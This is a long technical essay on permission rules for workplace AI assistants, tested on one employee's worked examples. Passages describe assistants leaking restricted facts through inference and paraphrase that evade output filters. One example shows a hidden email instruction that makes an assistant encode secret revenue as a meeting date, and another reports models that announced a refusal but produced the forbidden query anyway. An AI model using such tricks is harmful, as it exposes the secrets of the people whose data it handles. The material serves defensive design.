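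The whole-audience rule ensures that everyone has permission to see the information, but not that everyone needs to know it. If all fourteen colleagues can open the three Northfield notices, the assistant may tell all of them that the site might be closing.

### Models trained across compartments

Permission filtering works only if restricted material stays outside the model until somebody asks a question. An organisation could instead train a model on the material, and the model could then answer from what it had learned. Intelligence agencies have particular reason to worry about this because they divide secrets into compartments and give people access to each one according to their work.

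The journalist German (2026) interviewed two former CIA analysts about the problem for *These startups are racing to make AI safe*. One of them, Brian Raymond, describes an analyst who works on Iraq and doesn't need to read reports from secret sources about Chinese military technology. If her assistant had learned from every compartment, she might ask it for the real names of agents in Asia, and Raymond says that compartmentalization then "goes out the window". He now runs Unstructured, a company that prepares data for more secure systems, so he benefits from the concern. But Emily Harding, the other former analyst, now works at a think tank and sees the same dilemma, that a model with enough information to do its job "knows too much".

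German writes that the right prompts could expose any confidential file a model had touched in training. That is probably too strong, because models don't memorise everything. But an agency can't easily tell in advance what a model has retained, and a trained model has no access list for each fact. The agency could train a separate model for every combination of compartments that a person might have, but ten compartments allow

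2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023

combinations. A trained model would also struggle with an older duty. Under the 2009 order, anyone who writes a new document from several classified sources must list them, and a model generally can't identify which training documents an answer came from.

The alternative German describes is to keep the secrets in separate libraries and use a commercial model that never trained on them. When the Iraq analyst asks a question, the system searches only the library set up for her work and passes the relevant reports to the model. If she asks about China, it finds nothing. This restores the compartments, as long as somebody puts the right reports in each library and keeps the list of readers up to date.

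Agencies are also under pressure to move quickly. In April, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, handled only unclassified work, but an official said the department wanted AI tools at every classification level. In June, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on a directive calling for deeper partnerships with AI companies.

### Who learned what

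Organisations often can't list in advance every legitimate reason to open a file, so they review access afterwards. A hospital may let nurses open any record, then ask a nurse why she opened the file of a famous patient on another ward. The audit log records her name, the file and the time. That is usually enough to tell who saw the information, because a person who opens a file has probably read some of it, and few other people learn its contents at the same time.

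With an assistant, the log can be accurate and still give the wrong impression:

| What happened | What a log of file access shows | Who learned something |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant read 15 files and used one to answer Dana | 15 files read for Dana | Dana, from one file |
| The assistant answered Dana in a channel | One file read for Dana | Up to fourteen people |
| The leave agent told Dana about a custody dispute | One file read by a service account | Dana |
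| The assistant inferred the Northfield closure | Three routine notices read for Dana | Dana, about a plan that nobody opened |

The number of log entries also grows. If Dana asks 12 questions a day and the assistant reads 15 files for each, the log gains 180 entries a day, compared with 30 for the files she opens herself. An investigator may ask her why she read the board pack when she has never seen it.

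Microsoft's audit log also omits information that identifies the user's device and doesn't record when Copilot in Teams refers to a meeting transcript. If transcripts are turned off, Microsoft doesn't support auditing for Copilot in Teams. For Channel Agent, Microsoft supports auditing but not Insider Risk Management, its tool for detecting risky behaviour by employees.

In one respect, an assistant can leave better evidence than a file log. The log shows that the billing clerk opened her neighbour's record, but she can claim she needed it for an invoice. If the hospital keeps her prompts, it may find that she asked what was wrong with him. With Copilot, an investigator would have to look up the prompts separately from the audit log. Some secure systems of the kind German describes delete questions and answers from memory after each session. This keeps secrets from building up, but unless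 the agency keeps another copy, it also destroys the best evidence of what the analyst learned.

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* recommends logs that also record where information came from. For Dana's trip, such a log could link the answer to the lease notice, the hiring freeze and the hotel booking. The directors would still have to think to check that log, because the log for their own folder would show that nobody had opened the closure plan.

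## What a permission for AI access could say

Dana's assistant has only Dana's permissions, and the people who granted them were deciding what she could read. If her company wanted to decide separately what the assistant may do, it could choose among five kinds of rule, each based on a different fact: who is asking, whether the owner has agreed to AI use, which sources went into the answer, what the answer is for, or what the person has already learned.

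### The assistant may do whatever its user may do

Under this rule, software allows a request from the assistant exactly when it would allow the same request from the user. If *u* is the user, *o* an operation such as reading, and *d* a document,

auth(assistant for *u*, *o*, *d*) = auth(*u*, *o*, *d*)

Copilot's permission filtering mostly works this way. The best argument for the rule is that it needs no new settings. Anyone who can share a folder already knows how to use it, and if the company secretary corrects the access list for the board pack, the correction covers Dana and her assistant at once. The rule also lets a colleague with severe dyslexia ask questions to get the information that others get by reading.

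The rule fails because owners who let Dana read a file were relying on people reading slowly, one document at a time. It also gives owners no way to let Dana read a letter while keeping it out of her assistant's answers.

South (2025) adds an objection about accountability in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity. Many agents impersonate their users, so nobody can tell from a log whether Dana or her agent did something. South recommends delegated authority, in which each request carries both the user's identity and the agent's. Software that receives both can give the assistant the same access as Dana or less.

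### A separate right for AI processing

Here the assistant may use a document for Dana only if she may open it and somebody has also granted AI processing of it:

auth(assistant for *u*, read, *d*) = auth(*u*, read, *d*) and AI(*u*, *d*)

Microsoft's EXTRACT right comes close to a permission for AI access, but it also controls what people may copy by hand. A data loss prevention (DLP) rule that restricts Copilot is a better example because it doesn't change people's own access.

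A law firm that has promised a client that it will keep AI away from certain letters needs a rule like this, because a rule about finished answers would apply only after the AI had read the letters.

The main failure is that one right covers everything from a one-word answer to a verbatim clause. Someone also has to decide what a missing setting means. Suppose none of the 200,000 files Dana can open has an AI setting yet. If a missing setting means yes, the company has the same-as-user rule for all but the few files someone has restricted. If it means no, the assistant can't use a file until someone has reviewed it, and reviewing them all at a minute each would take one person about 83 working weeks. Setting the right by label is quicker, but it works only for files that have labels.

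### The strictest restriction among the sources

Both of those rules control what goes into the model. A company could instead require the model's output to carry restrictions at least as strict as those on every source. This idea comes from information flow control, a branch of computer security that attaches labels to data and tracks them as programs use the data.

The labels have to form a lattice, a structure that Dorothy Denning applied to this problem in 1976. *Flowsh* (2026), a paper on a command-line tool for AI agents, gives the two requirements. There must be an order, so that software can tell when one label is at least as strict as another. There must also be a join, which takes two labels and returns the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. If an answer *r* draws on documents *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, and ⊔ stands for the join, the rule is

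label(*r*) = label(*d*₁) ⊔ label(*d*₂) ⊔ … ⊔ label(*d*ₙ)

When labels can be ranked, such as General, Confidential and Highly Confidential, the join is the higher one. But neither "legal department only" nor "human resources only" is stricter than the other. *Flowsh* describes a lattice that handles such cases by making each label a set of permitted readers. The join is then the set of readers that the sources share. *APPA* (2026), another system for agents, combines reader sets the same way. If the supplier contract is open to Dana, Bob and Priya, and the lease notice to Dana, Priya and Tom, an answer based on both may go to Dana and Priya.

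*Flowsh* lets data leave the system only if every recipient may read it. This resembles the whole-audience rule for group chats, except that the restriction stays with the answer and would still apply if Dana forwarded it a week later.

The best argument for the strictest-source rule is that it still restricts information after it leaves the original file. Once Ann lets Bob read something, ordinary access control doesn't limit what he does with the information.

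The strongest form of information flow control aims for noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. It requires that changing the secret data make no difference to anything a person without access can observe. Dana's company could run a rough test by asking the assistant the same questions from her account before and after changing a figure in the directors' closure plan. If an answer changed because of the new figure, information would be leaking from the folder.

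But the assistant could pass that test and still tell Dana that Northfield is closing, because it never used the plan. The directors' decision reached her through the three notices, whose authors acted outside the software. Noninterference is too strict for the pay survey, because changing one salary changes the average. Any useful release of restricted information therefore needs an exception, which computer scientists call declassification.

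### Microsoft's label inheritance

Microsoft already applies part of the strictest-source rule. In an example from a Microsoft training course, Copilot drafts a proposal from a financial analysis labelled "Highly Confidential" and a competitive brief labelled "Confidential", and the proposal becomes "Highly Confidential".

An inherited label replaces an existing label of lower priority, but never one of higher priority. This holds whether a person chose the existing label, software applied it automatically, or it was the default for a user or a document library. For example, if Dana labels a document "General" and then asks Copilot to add material from a confidential file, Copilot replaces her label with the file's label. Microsoft notes that its other automatic labelling doesn't replace a lower label that somebody chose by hand.

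Copilot leaves the text out if it can't apply the label because the destination is read-only, the user lacks the right to change the label on an encrypted file, or the organisation hasn't made the label available to that user. This is sensible because it keeps the source protected, although it's less convenient for the user. Microsoft also prevents users from sending Copilot's text to a new document if the source's author chose the encryption permissions personally, because inheritance doesn't work for such files.

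Other gaps let text through without a label. According to the course, label inheritance works only in Word, PowerPoint and Outlook. Material from Teams chats has no label that Copilot can pass on, and Copilot Chat doesn't recognise labels on data it gets from outside systems through plugins. Administrators also can't stop people from copying Channel Agent's replies or an agent in another channel from using them.

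Even where inheritance works, choosing the label with the highest priority doesn't always produce a true join, which would admit only people who may read all the sources. Suppose one source is encrypted for the legal department and another for human resources, and the human resources label has the higher priority. A document based on both would get that label, so everyone in human resources could read passages from the legal file.

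### Label creep

The main failure of the strictest-source rule is label creep, in which labels spread and rise until nearly everything is at the highest level. Language models make this worse because nobody can reliably trace which inputs influenced which sentence of the output. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls this an open challenge and concludes that, for now, software has to assume a model's output carries the labels of every input. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) takes the same conservative approach in its design.

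Some invented numbers show how fast this can happen. Suppose 2% of the company's files are Highly Confidential, and the assistant takes in 15 files for each answer without regard to their labels. The chance that at least one is Highly Confidential is

1 − 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 26%

The whole answer then gets that label, even if the assistant used only a harmless file about parking. Now suppose employees save their answers as documents, and a later answer draws on 15 of them. The chance becomes

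1 − 0.98²²⁵ ≈ 99%

Label creep predates language models. *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (2019) measured it in ordinary programs and found that it increased steadily in most of them as they ran. Its peak averaged 20% across the programs, and stricter tracking made it worse. The figure was fairly low because the study's policies targeted known security problems. A company that labels most of its files would probably see more label creep.

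Better system design can slow the spread. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents that shared tasks of up to 20 steps. An agent that had handled sensitive material kept a high label from then on. Dividing the work among more agents reduced the share of steps that introduced the high label or ran under it, because each agent had a separate memory, but it could also greatly increase the number of connections to monitor. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also helped. At Dana's company, one agent would handle salary data and another would handle travel.

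Some of the loss remained even when every agent could send results directly to the agent that needed them. The simulation used random tasks and no language model, so the size of these effects may differ in an office. But its main conclusion is hard to dispute. If labels can otherwise only rise, an organisation eventually needs a safe way to lower them. Another approach is to drop the labels of inputs that did not influence the output. *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the label creep this way on one agent, though it missed some inputs that did influence the output.

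### Who may lower a label

Dana shouldn't decide alone, because she wants to share her document and the restriction protects somebody else. In the late 1990s, Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov proposed that each owner could relax only the restrictions that owner had imposed. Human resources could then release the pay averages, but releasing a document that combined them with the supplier contract would also require the contract owner's consent.

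This is fair but slow. If 400 employees each ask 12 questions a day and 26% of the answers get the highest label, the company produces about 1,250 such answers daily. If employees ask to share one in ten more widely, owners get about 125 requests a day. The owners would soon approve most requests without looking at them.

A model could do the checking instead. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a separate model call receives only the protected records and the proposed output, and approves the output only if the two are unrelated in meaning. This check would release the answer about parking but never a summary of the contract, since a summary is bound to be related to its source. *APPA* adds a useful safeguard for software that labels unlabelled data. Someone sets a ceiling in advance on who may see the data, so a mistaken label can't open it to more people than the ceiling allows.

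For Dana's company, the practical answer is probably to let software lower labels on unrelated text and to have owners approve kinds of release, such as department averages, in advance. Owners would then need to check only unusual summaries one by one.

### A declared purpose

Under a purpose rule, the assistant may use a document only if the document's owner allows the purpose of the request. Ji-Won Byun, Elisa Bertino and Ninghui Li developed purpose-based access control for databases in 2005. They arranged purposes in a tree, so that permission for "marketing" also covers narrower purposes such as "direct mail". The owner can list both allowed and prohibited purposes, and a prohibition overrides a conflicting permission.

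Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu's usage control model, published in full in 2004, also covers what happens after somebody gets access. A decision can depend on authorisations (facts about the user and the item), obligations (things the user must do) and conditions (circumstances such as the time). Software can check all of these before and during use. Using an item can also change the facts behind the next decision. For example, if a user is allowed a fixed number of viewings, each one reduces the number left.

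For the board pack, the company secretary could have allowed access for work on that year's budget, required readers to agree not to circulate the figures, and ended access when the budget closed. Dana's access would have lapsed almost three years ago without anyone reviewing it. The best argument for the rule is that owners usually have a purpose in mind when they share something, and the software could finally record it.

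The obvious failure is that people can lie. If Dana only has to type "budget work" into a box, the rule stops honest people who notice that they have no reason to look, and nobody else. A company can check purposes in several better ways:

- **Tie the purpose to a program.** A hospital's billing clerk starts a task called "prepare invoice", and the program fetches only the date and type of treatment. She doesn't state a purpose because the program has only one. This works for routine tasks but not for an assistant that answers any question.
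- **Match it to a record that somebody else made.** The software can require an open invoice for the patient, or check that Dana's manager has assigned her to this year's budget. The clerk can't look up her neighbour unless the hospital is billing him.
- **Compare it with the question.** A model can judge whether "What was he treated for?" serves an invoice. It will catch careless curiosity, but a person can rephrase the question until it passes.
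- **Check afterwards.** An auditor can compare the stated purpose with the prompts and with what the person did next. This deters misuse but doesn't prevent it.

The second method is the most reliable, because the clerk would need a colleague's help to fake the evidence. It still allows some misuse, since a clerk with a genuine invoice may also be curious about the patient.

South proposes a related method, intent-based authorisation. A user approves an aim in ordinary language, such as booking travel for a conference, and the system translates it into the few specific permissions the task needs. Ordinary software then enforces those permissions, so the assistant stays within them even if it misunderstands the instruction. South also describes a Google payments protocol in which the user's signed instruction serves as proof of what she asked for. Neither method shows why she asked, so they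 restrain an assistant that exceeds its task better than they restrain a user with a bad motive.

That could still help with Northfield, where Dana had no bad motive. A travel task might need the lease notice but not the hiring freeze. But writing hundreds of such policies would be hard. *SPA* (2026), a paper on agents that remember earlier queries, points out that detailed policies can express restrictions that labels can't, but that the protection depends on every policy being complete and correct.

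### A limit on what someone may combine or learn

The last rule takes account of history. Let *h* be everything that a person has already received and *r* the next answer. The assistant may give the answer only if

leak(*h*, *r*) ≤ limit

where "leak" measures what the answers reveal together. The Chinese Wall policy for consultants is a simple version that prohibits particular combinations. The rule's great advantage is that it can deal with a series of harmless answers that give away a secret, which a check on each document can't do.

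For numerical answers, such as the pay averages, the privacy budget measures how much is revealed. This works because a statistician can define what counts as one record, limit how much that record can change a total, and prove how the privacy losses from several answers add up.

Prose has none of these properties. "The site will close in May" could count as one fact or several, since it also implies that jobs will go and that suppliers will lose a customer. Removing one document can change an answer from "yes" to "no", so there is no natural limit on a document's influence. And the amounts revealed can't simply be added up, because two sentences may reveal the same thing or, like the Northfield notices, together reveal something that neither contains.

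*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests replacing fixed labels with fuzzy ones that record how much information an output carries about each labelled input. The idea comes from quantitative information flow, which usually measures leaks in bits. But bits measure uncertainty rather than importance. If 1% of sites close in a given year, a truthful answer to "Is this site closing?" carries only 0.08 bits on average, because the answer is nearly always no. A random ten-digit telephone number carries about 33 bits. If the company limited answers to an average of one bit, the assistant could reveal the closure but not the hotel's telephone number.

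The directors could get a better measure by naming the secret. They could tell the assistant that no answer may lead anyone outside their group to put the probability of a Northfield closure above 50%. The assistant would then have to estimate what Dana already knows, which nobody can do precisely. The list of secrets would also need protection. A refusal could be a clue too, since Dana may wonder why the assistant discusses hotels near every site except Northfield.

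Counting requests is much easier. South suggests allowing some agents only a fixed number of operations, so that a compromised agent can do limited damage before somebody revokes its access. But a count is a crude way to limit what a user can learn. Ten questions were enough to pin down the repair costs in the consultant's report, and a limit low enough to prevent that would make the assistant too restricted for anyone to use.

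### Which rules the standards bodies support

The recent proposals on agent identity mostly reject the same-as-user rule. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, recommends that agents have their own identifiers, credentials and entitlements, bound to the person or system that operates them. This supports a separate right for AI, at least in the sense that an agent's entitlements could differ from its user's. The post also favours narrow access for each task, and points to Rich Authorization Requests, a standard for requesting specific permissions instead of broad ones, and Transaction Tokens, a specification for narrowing authority as one agent hands work to another.

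The same post warns against relying on people to approve every step, because they start clicking "allow" by reflex. Any rule that sends owners frequent requests, including requests to lower labels, has the same problem.

NIST has only asked questions about the harder rules. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked how to determine the sensitivity of data that an agent has aggregated, and whether a user may see the aggregated response. The strictest-source rule and a limit on learning are two possible answers. Booth and colleagues also asked how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, which a purpose rule would require, and proposed exploring ways to track where an agent's inputs came from, which the strictest-source rule would require.

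The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), and NIST plans a demonstration project. But the draft excludes retrieval-augmented generation, the basic design in which a system looks up passages and a model answers from them. Although the draft would cover an assistant that also takes actions, it might not cover one that only answers Dana's questions. NIST may cover such assistants in a separate series of security guidelines, which lists them as their own use case.

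South's white paper for the OpenID Foundation goes furthest, recommending not only delegated authority and intent-based authorisation but also that an agent's permissions be managed consistently with those of the people who will see its output. In its example, a chief financial officer's agent answers questions in a chat channel and discloses salaries that the other members are not allowed to see. South notes that the agent has no standard way to find the permissions that everyone in the channel shares. This supports applying the strictest-source rule to the whole set of readers.

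Companies can't necessarily buy such rules yet. In March, a community group of the OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that both people and agents expect finer-grained access control than organisations have put in place.

### The five rules and Dana's six items

The next table assumes that the settings are sensible and that software enforces them perfectly. Each of the last four rules applies in addition to Dana's existing permissions. "Intended" means she gets what the owner meant her to have, "blocks" means the rule prevents work that would have been useful to her, and "leaks" means she or somebody else learns more than the owner meant them to.

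| | Same as user | Separate AI right | Strictest source | Declared purpose | Limit on learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Board pack | Leaks | Intended | Leaks | Intended | Leaks |
| (b) View-only contract | Leaks | Blocks | Intended | Leaks | Leaks one clause, not hundreds |
| (c) Confidential email | Leaks | Blocks | Intended | Leaks | Leaks |
| (d) Redacted complaint report | Leaks | Blocks and leaks | Leaks | Leaks less | Intended |
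| (e) Pay averages | Leaks | Blocks and leaks | Blocks | Leaks | Intended |
| (f) Northfield notices | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks less | Intended |

The same-as-user rule can leak information in every row, but not every answer does. The email leaks only if Dana's answer reaches someone other than its six recipients. The contract leaks if the software counts summarizing it as viewing it.

A separate AI right suits the board pack, since Dana no longer needs the pack. It works badly for the complaint report. If human resources withholds the right, the assistant can't summarise the report, but Dana can still read it herself and then ask who was travelling on 14 March. She can also still subtract one pay average from another by hand. The owners of the Northfield notices would have no reason to withhold the right from such routine announcements.

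The strictest-source rule works best for the contract and the email, because their owners worry about where the text goes next. Dana could ask about price rises and read the reply, but the reply would carry the contract's ban on copying. Microsoft's and Google's settings can't currently do this. The email needs a label naming its six readers, because a label that said only "Confidential" would let the answer reach anyone with access to confidential material. The rule doesn't help with the board pack, because Dana is on the access list. In the pay survey, it would hide even the averages until human resources gave them a lower label.

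How much a purpose rule would reduce the Northfield leak depends on how narrowly somebody defines "booking a trip". Leaving out the hiring freeze lowers the probability of a closure from about 83% to about 50%, and leaving out the hotel booking as well lowers it to 9%. The complaint report is similar. A request to learn from the complaint doesn't need the travel records, but Dana could see them under another purpose and make the connection herself.

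The limit on learning looks strong in the last three rows only because the table assumes that somebody has named the secrets and can measure what Dana knows. That assumption is realistic for the pay survey, though the figures for small groups would be rough. It is mostly not yet realistic for the complaint report and the notices.

### Seven verbs

The owners of the six items were worried about different actions, which is why no single rule suits them all. A policy could instead grant those actions separately:

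| Verb | What it would let the assistant do | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Reveal that an item exists | Not for the board pack, unless Dana is working on the budget |
| Open | Take in the item's text | Not for a letter that a law firm has promised to keep from AI |
| Quote | Give the exact wording | Not for the supplier contract |
| Summarise | Give the content in other words or as a total | For the contract, and for salaries that Dana can't open herself |
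| Combine | Use the item in the same answer as others | Not for the complaint report and travel records |
| Infer | State a conclusion that no source contains | Not about who complained |
| Pass on | Give the answer to anyone except the person who asked | Only to the six recipients of the email |

For the contract, the owner would grant "find", "open" and "summarise" but not "quote" or "pass on". Dana could then ask about price rises without getting a copy of the clause, although a close paraphrase would still be borderline. For the pay survey, the assistant would have "open" and Dana wouldn't, so it could calculate an average from salaries she never sees. Because the assistant would have more access than she does, the policy would also need to limit how many overlapping averages she gets.

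Seven yes-or-no choices allow 128 settings for each file, and some authors already forget about the EXTRACT right. Most employees would need a few ready-made bundles, such as "answer questions but don't quote", and a carefully chosen default. A bundle could include find, open, quote, summarise and pass on, because a file's owner can sensibly decide these for that file alone.

Combine and infer are different because the property manager can't know that a lease notice will become sensitive next to a hotel booking, and shouldn't have to guess. The directors know they want to keep the closure quiet, so the permission should apply to the secret instead of the notices. Under this rule, no answer may state or imply that Northfield will close unless the person asking is a director. The three notices would keep their ordinary settings, and the directors would have to maintain the rule until they announced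 the closure.

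## Where the new rules can be enforced

To keep Dana from learning about the Northfield closure, the directors need software that applies their rule. It can act before the model reads anything, inside the model while it works, or after the model has written an answer. Before the model reads, the software can look up who is asking and who may open each file, but it can't yet check the answer. Once the answer is written, the software can check it but may not be able to tell which file each sentence came from.

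### Before the model reads

Permission filtering happens here. Ordinary software compares a file's settings with facts about the person asking. This check is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same result.

*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) describes an access check with fixed rules, built for an imaginary clinic with 105 documents and 24 people. It lets a doctor's AI assistant use a patient's chart only if the chart's label admits doctors and the clinic has assigned that doctor to that patient. The check doesn't use the question as input, so the question's wording can't change the decision. Its decisions matched the researchers' own policy for all 2,520 combinations of person and document, as those of any program that correctly implemented the policy would.

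The more informative test replaced the researchers' labels with labels written by AI models. Across seven configurations, the same gate released 9 to 64 documents that it should have withheld, and withheld 26 to 100 that it should have released. The models matched the researchers' sensitivity level for 78% to 86% of documents, but matched the list of permitted roles for only 23% to 80%. Somebody decided which roles to permit, and the text of a document may not reveal that decision. One person wrote the researchers' labels, so some mismatches may be reasonable disagreements. But the models' labels also varied between runs. When the models labelled the same documents five times, 13 to 124 of the gate's decisions changed, depending on the model.

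If its settings are reliable, a fixed check can enforce the same-as-user rule, a separate right for AI, a limit based on the whole audience, and a purpose tied to a record such as an open invoice. It can also work out the strictest label among the sources, because the source files passed through it. Only a check at this point can enforce a law firm's promise that no AI will process a client's letters.

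The check can't take into account what the model will write. Thornton and colleagues say their gate governs "delivery, not utterance". The gate would give Dana's assistant all three Northfield notices because she may open each of them. It would also give the assistant the board pack, because it can't detect that the access list is out of date.

A filter can't hold back what a model learned in training, either. *ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) treated spell descriptions from the game Dungeons & Dragons as restricted documents, each open only to certain types of character. A fixed filter withheld the descriptions correctly, but the model sometimes explained a forbidden spell anyway, using its general training. A company's private files raise this problem only if the company has trained a model on them.

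### Models trained on restricted documents

Bhatt and colleagues propose a fixed rule that only people with permission to open every document in such a model's training data may use the model. Microsoft offers an initial version of this rule in Copilot Tuning, its product for training models on a company's own documents.

The rule can be applied using a diagram with documents on one side, people on the other, and a line from each person to every document they may open. A model is safe only if everyone who can use it has a line to every document it was trained on. Suppose 400 employees may open 10,000 documents, and the 30 engineers among them may open another 2,000. The company can train one model on the 10,000 documents for all employees, or another on all 12,000 for the engineers. If the training data also includes a legal memo that only two engineers may open, only those two can use the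 model.

Finding the combination with the most lines is very hard for a large company, so Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut. For each distinct access list, they collect every document that everyone on the list may open, then add to the list anyone else who may open all of them. Counting lines favours broad models over specialised ones. Here the general model has 4 million lines and the engineers' model has 360,000, but the engineers might find theirs far more useful.

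This rule prevents the model from revealing a document to someone who can't open it, but a model trained on the three Northfield notices could still infer the closure and tell Dana about it.

### When someone withdraws permission

Suppose the company secretary removes Dana's group from the board pack's access list. An assistant that relies on a copy of the list can keep using the pack for her until its copy is updated. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of security methods, describes designs that check permissions again just before passages reach the model, which would help if the check uses the current list. But text the assistant has already derived from the pack, such as a saved chat or an agent's notes, may have no link to that list.

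In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) studied a similar problem in five memory systems for AI agents. They gave each system an old policy and its replacement. In one scenario, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release and the new one forbade it. No system enforced the change in every case. Sometimes a system never recorded that the old policy had ended. In other cases, it recorded this but didn't pass it on to the application, or it marked the policy as revoked and returned it anyway. Two systems returned both policies, ranked the old one higher in every scenario, and led agents to take the forbidden action in more than two out of five trials. These records were policies rather than access permissions, but marking a permission as withdrawn likewise has no effect unless the software checks the mark each time it reads the record.

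A trained model has no separate record for each document that a company could mark. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the knowledge in a model as "highly entangled and distributed across the network", so a company can't simply delete one document from it. If someone loses access to a document the model was trained on, Bhatt and colleagues' rule requires the company to either take the model away from that person or train a new one without the document.

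Suppose the company trained a model on 50,000 documents, and each week 1 in 1,000 of them loses a reader. If each of those 50 weekly withdrawals affects a different person, all 400 employees will have lost access to the model after eight weeks. Bhatt and colleagues recognise that access lists change but leave the problem to future work. Until somebody solves it, a company would do better to train only on material that will stay open to everyone, such as templates and style guides, and use retrieval for the rest.

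### Inside the model

A company can also try to make the model itself enforce permissions. This could cover restrictions that a filter can't, because it works while the model is generating its answer.

*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models that turn ordinary questions into database queries. The researchers added four roles to each of 233 databases. One could read everything, one only some tables, one only some columns, and one very little. A fixed program determined which requests each role was allowed to make, so the researchers could check every decision the models made.

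The study compared three designs. In the first, a single model read the rules and either wrote the query or refused. In the second, one model wrote the query and another checked it against the rules. The third used small models trained on examples of permitted and refused requests. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the separate check always improved the combined score for refusals. Training worked very well on databases like those in the training examples, where only 6% of the best model's refusals were mistakes, compared with 44% on the other, more complex databases.

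Longer policies made matters worse:

| Average length of the policy | Two models: leak rate | Two models: refusals that were mistakes | Trained model: leak rate | Trained model: refusals that were mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 characters | 5.5% | 14% | 8.0% | 33% |
| 8,000 characters | 17.3% | 33% | 20.0% | 44% |
| 22,700 characters | 33.0% | 47% | 40.0% | 55% |

The leak rates are doubtful. Klisura and colleagues define them as the share of forbidden requests that the system allowed, but they also report that the two-model design refused 97.4% of forbidden requests under the longest policies, which would put its leak rate below 3%. The share of mistaken refusals grows whichever figure is right.

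Some smaller models also wrote "Access Denied" and then produced the forbidden query. The models in this study are old, and current ones would probably do better. A database can enforce rules about tables and columns without any model, so the study is mainly useful as a test of how well models follow a clear rule. Klisura and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to summaries and reports, where violations are subtler.

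Three methods from 2026 go further into how the model works. Two of them change its activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. For the same question, these numbers differ according to whose permissions the model has in its instructions. Zhang and colleagues average them over sample questions for each department and call each average an anchor. When Dana asks something, their software measures how far the activations are from her department's anchor. If they are close, the model answers normally, and if they are very far away, it refuses. In between, the software adds this correction to the activations *h*:

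α(*c* − *h*) − β Σ(*c*ⱼ − *h*)

Here *c* is her department's anchor, and the sum runs over the anchors *c*ⱼ of departments whose information she is not allowed to see. The correction pulls the model towards what she is allowed to know and, much more weakly, pushes it away from the rest. α and β set the strength of each effect.

*Permit* also corrects activations, but it learns a separate correction for each permission level. It confines these corrections to a small part of the model's activations because permissions affect relatively few directions. In one model with 3,584 dimensions, 13 captured 80% of the differences between permissions. The tests used medical-system records with four roles and four permission levels for each.

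*Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to write out a check before it answers, listing which permission the question needs, which permission the user has, and whether they match. In one test, the model refused none of the permitted requests. When the researchers inserted a false statement into the check, such as that the permissions didn't match when they did, the model refused all of them. So the check controls the answer even when the check is wrong.

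| Method | Restricted content let through | Permitted content lost |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.5% to 0.9% | 16% to 25% of permitted requests not satisfied |
| Written check (Li and colleagues) | Up to 0.1% for users with the wrong permission, up to 6.5% for users with none | Accuracy between 1.5 points higher and 10.3 points lower than with ordinary training |
| Learned correction (*Permit*) | 0.0% and 2.5% on two models | 19% and 22% of permitted facts missing |

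Most of the losses in the last column probably don't come from the access controls. Even with no access controls, the two models in *Permit* missed 19% and 29% of the permitted facts. When the permission rules were only in the prompt, the models Zhang and colleagues tested failed to satisfy 16% to 24% of permitted requests.

The measured leak rates may be too low. Zhang and colleagues counted restricted terms, so they could have missed paraphrases. Li and colleagues counted any response containing "Sorry" as a refusal, even if the model then answered.

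All three methods also depend on the permissions they receive, so none would detect that the board pack's access list was wrong. The tests covered restricted subjects, departments and fields, but not conclusions drawn from documents the user is allowed to open. Zhang and colleagues expect their method to perform poorly when an answer combines several departments' information, and it doesn't track what a user learns over a long conversation. *Permit* offers no formal guarantee and is meant to strengthen existing access control, not replace it. Companies that rent a closed model usually can't change its activations.

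### After the model writes

An output filter checks the finished answer and works well on anything with a fixed form, such as a card number or a name on a list. It could also enforce a "summarise but don't quote" rule for the supplier contract by blocking any answer that shares eight consecutive words with the contract.

A filter on the assistant's answers fails when the same information is expressed differently. Suppose the company blocks answers that mention Northfield together with "closing", "closure" or "shut". The assistant might still tell Dana that the company doesn't seem to need the Northfield building after May. The administrator could add that wording to the list, but couldn't anticipate every other way to say it.

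Bhatt and colleagues give an extreme example. An attacker sends Alice an email with a hidden instruction to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose a meeting on that day of the month. The revenue is $7 million, so Alice's assistant suggests 7 May. A filter would have to block ordinary dates to stop this leak. A check before retrieval would stop it because the assistant could use the revenue figure only if the recipient was also allowed to see it.

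A model can filter answers by their meaning instead of their wording. In the spell experiment, Lorenzo and colleagues used a model to check both questions and answers. The best version blocked 91% of the requests it should have blocked, and 13% of its blocks were mistakes. The fixed filter did better, blocking 98% with 11% of its blocks mistaken, but the game's rules are lists, which suit a fixed filter. When models checked only the answers, they caught between 44% and 87% of forbidden requests, depending on the model. These were small models that a company could run itself.

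In the closure case, a judging model can block the conclusion whichever notices led to it, which no filter on sources can do. But the model would need to be given the secret and what Dana had already learned.

### What 99% means

Suppose a large company's employees ask its assistant 10,000 questions a day that touch restricted content, and the model respects permissions 99% of the time. The number of errors is

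10,000 × 0.01 = 100 a day

or about 25,000 in a working year. If half are mistaken refusals, the company still has 50 leaks a day.

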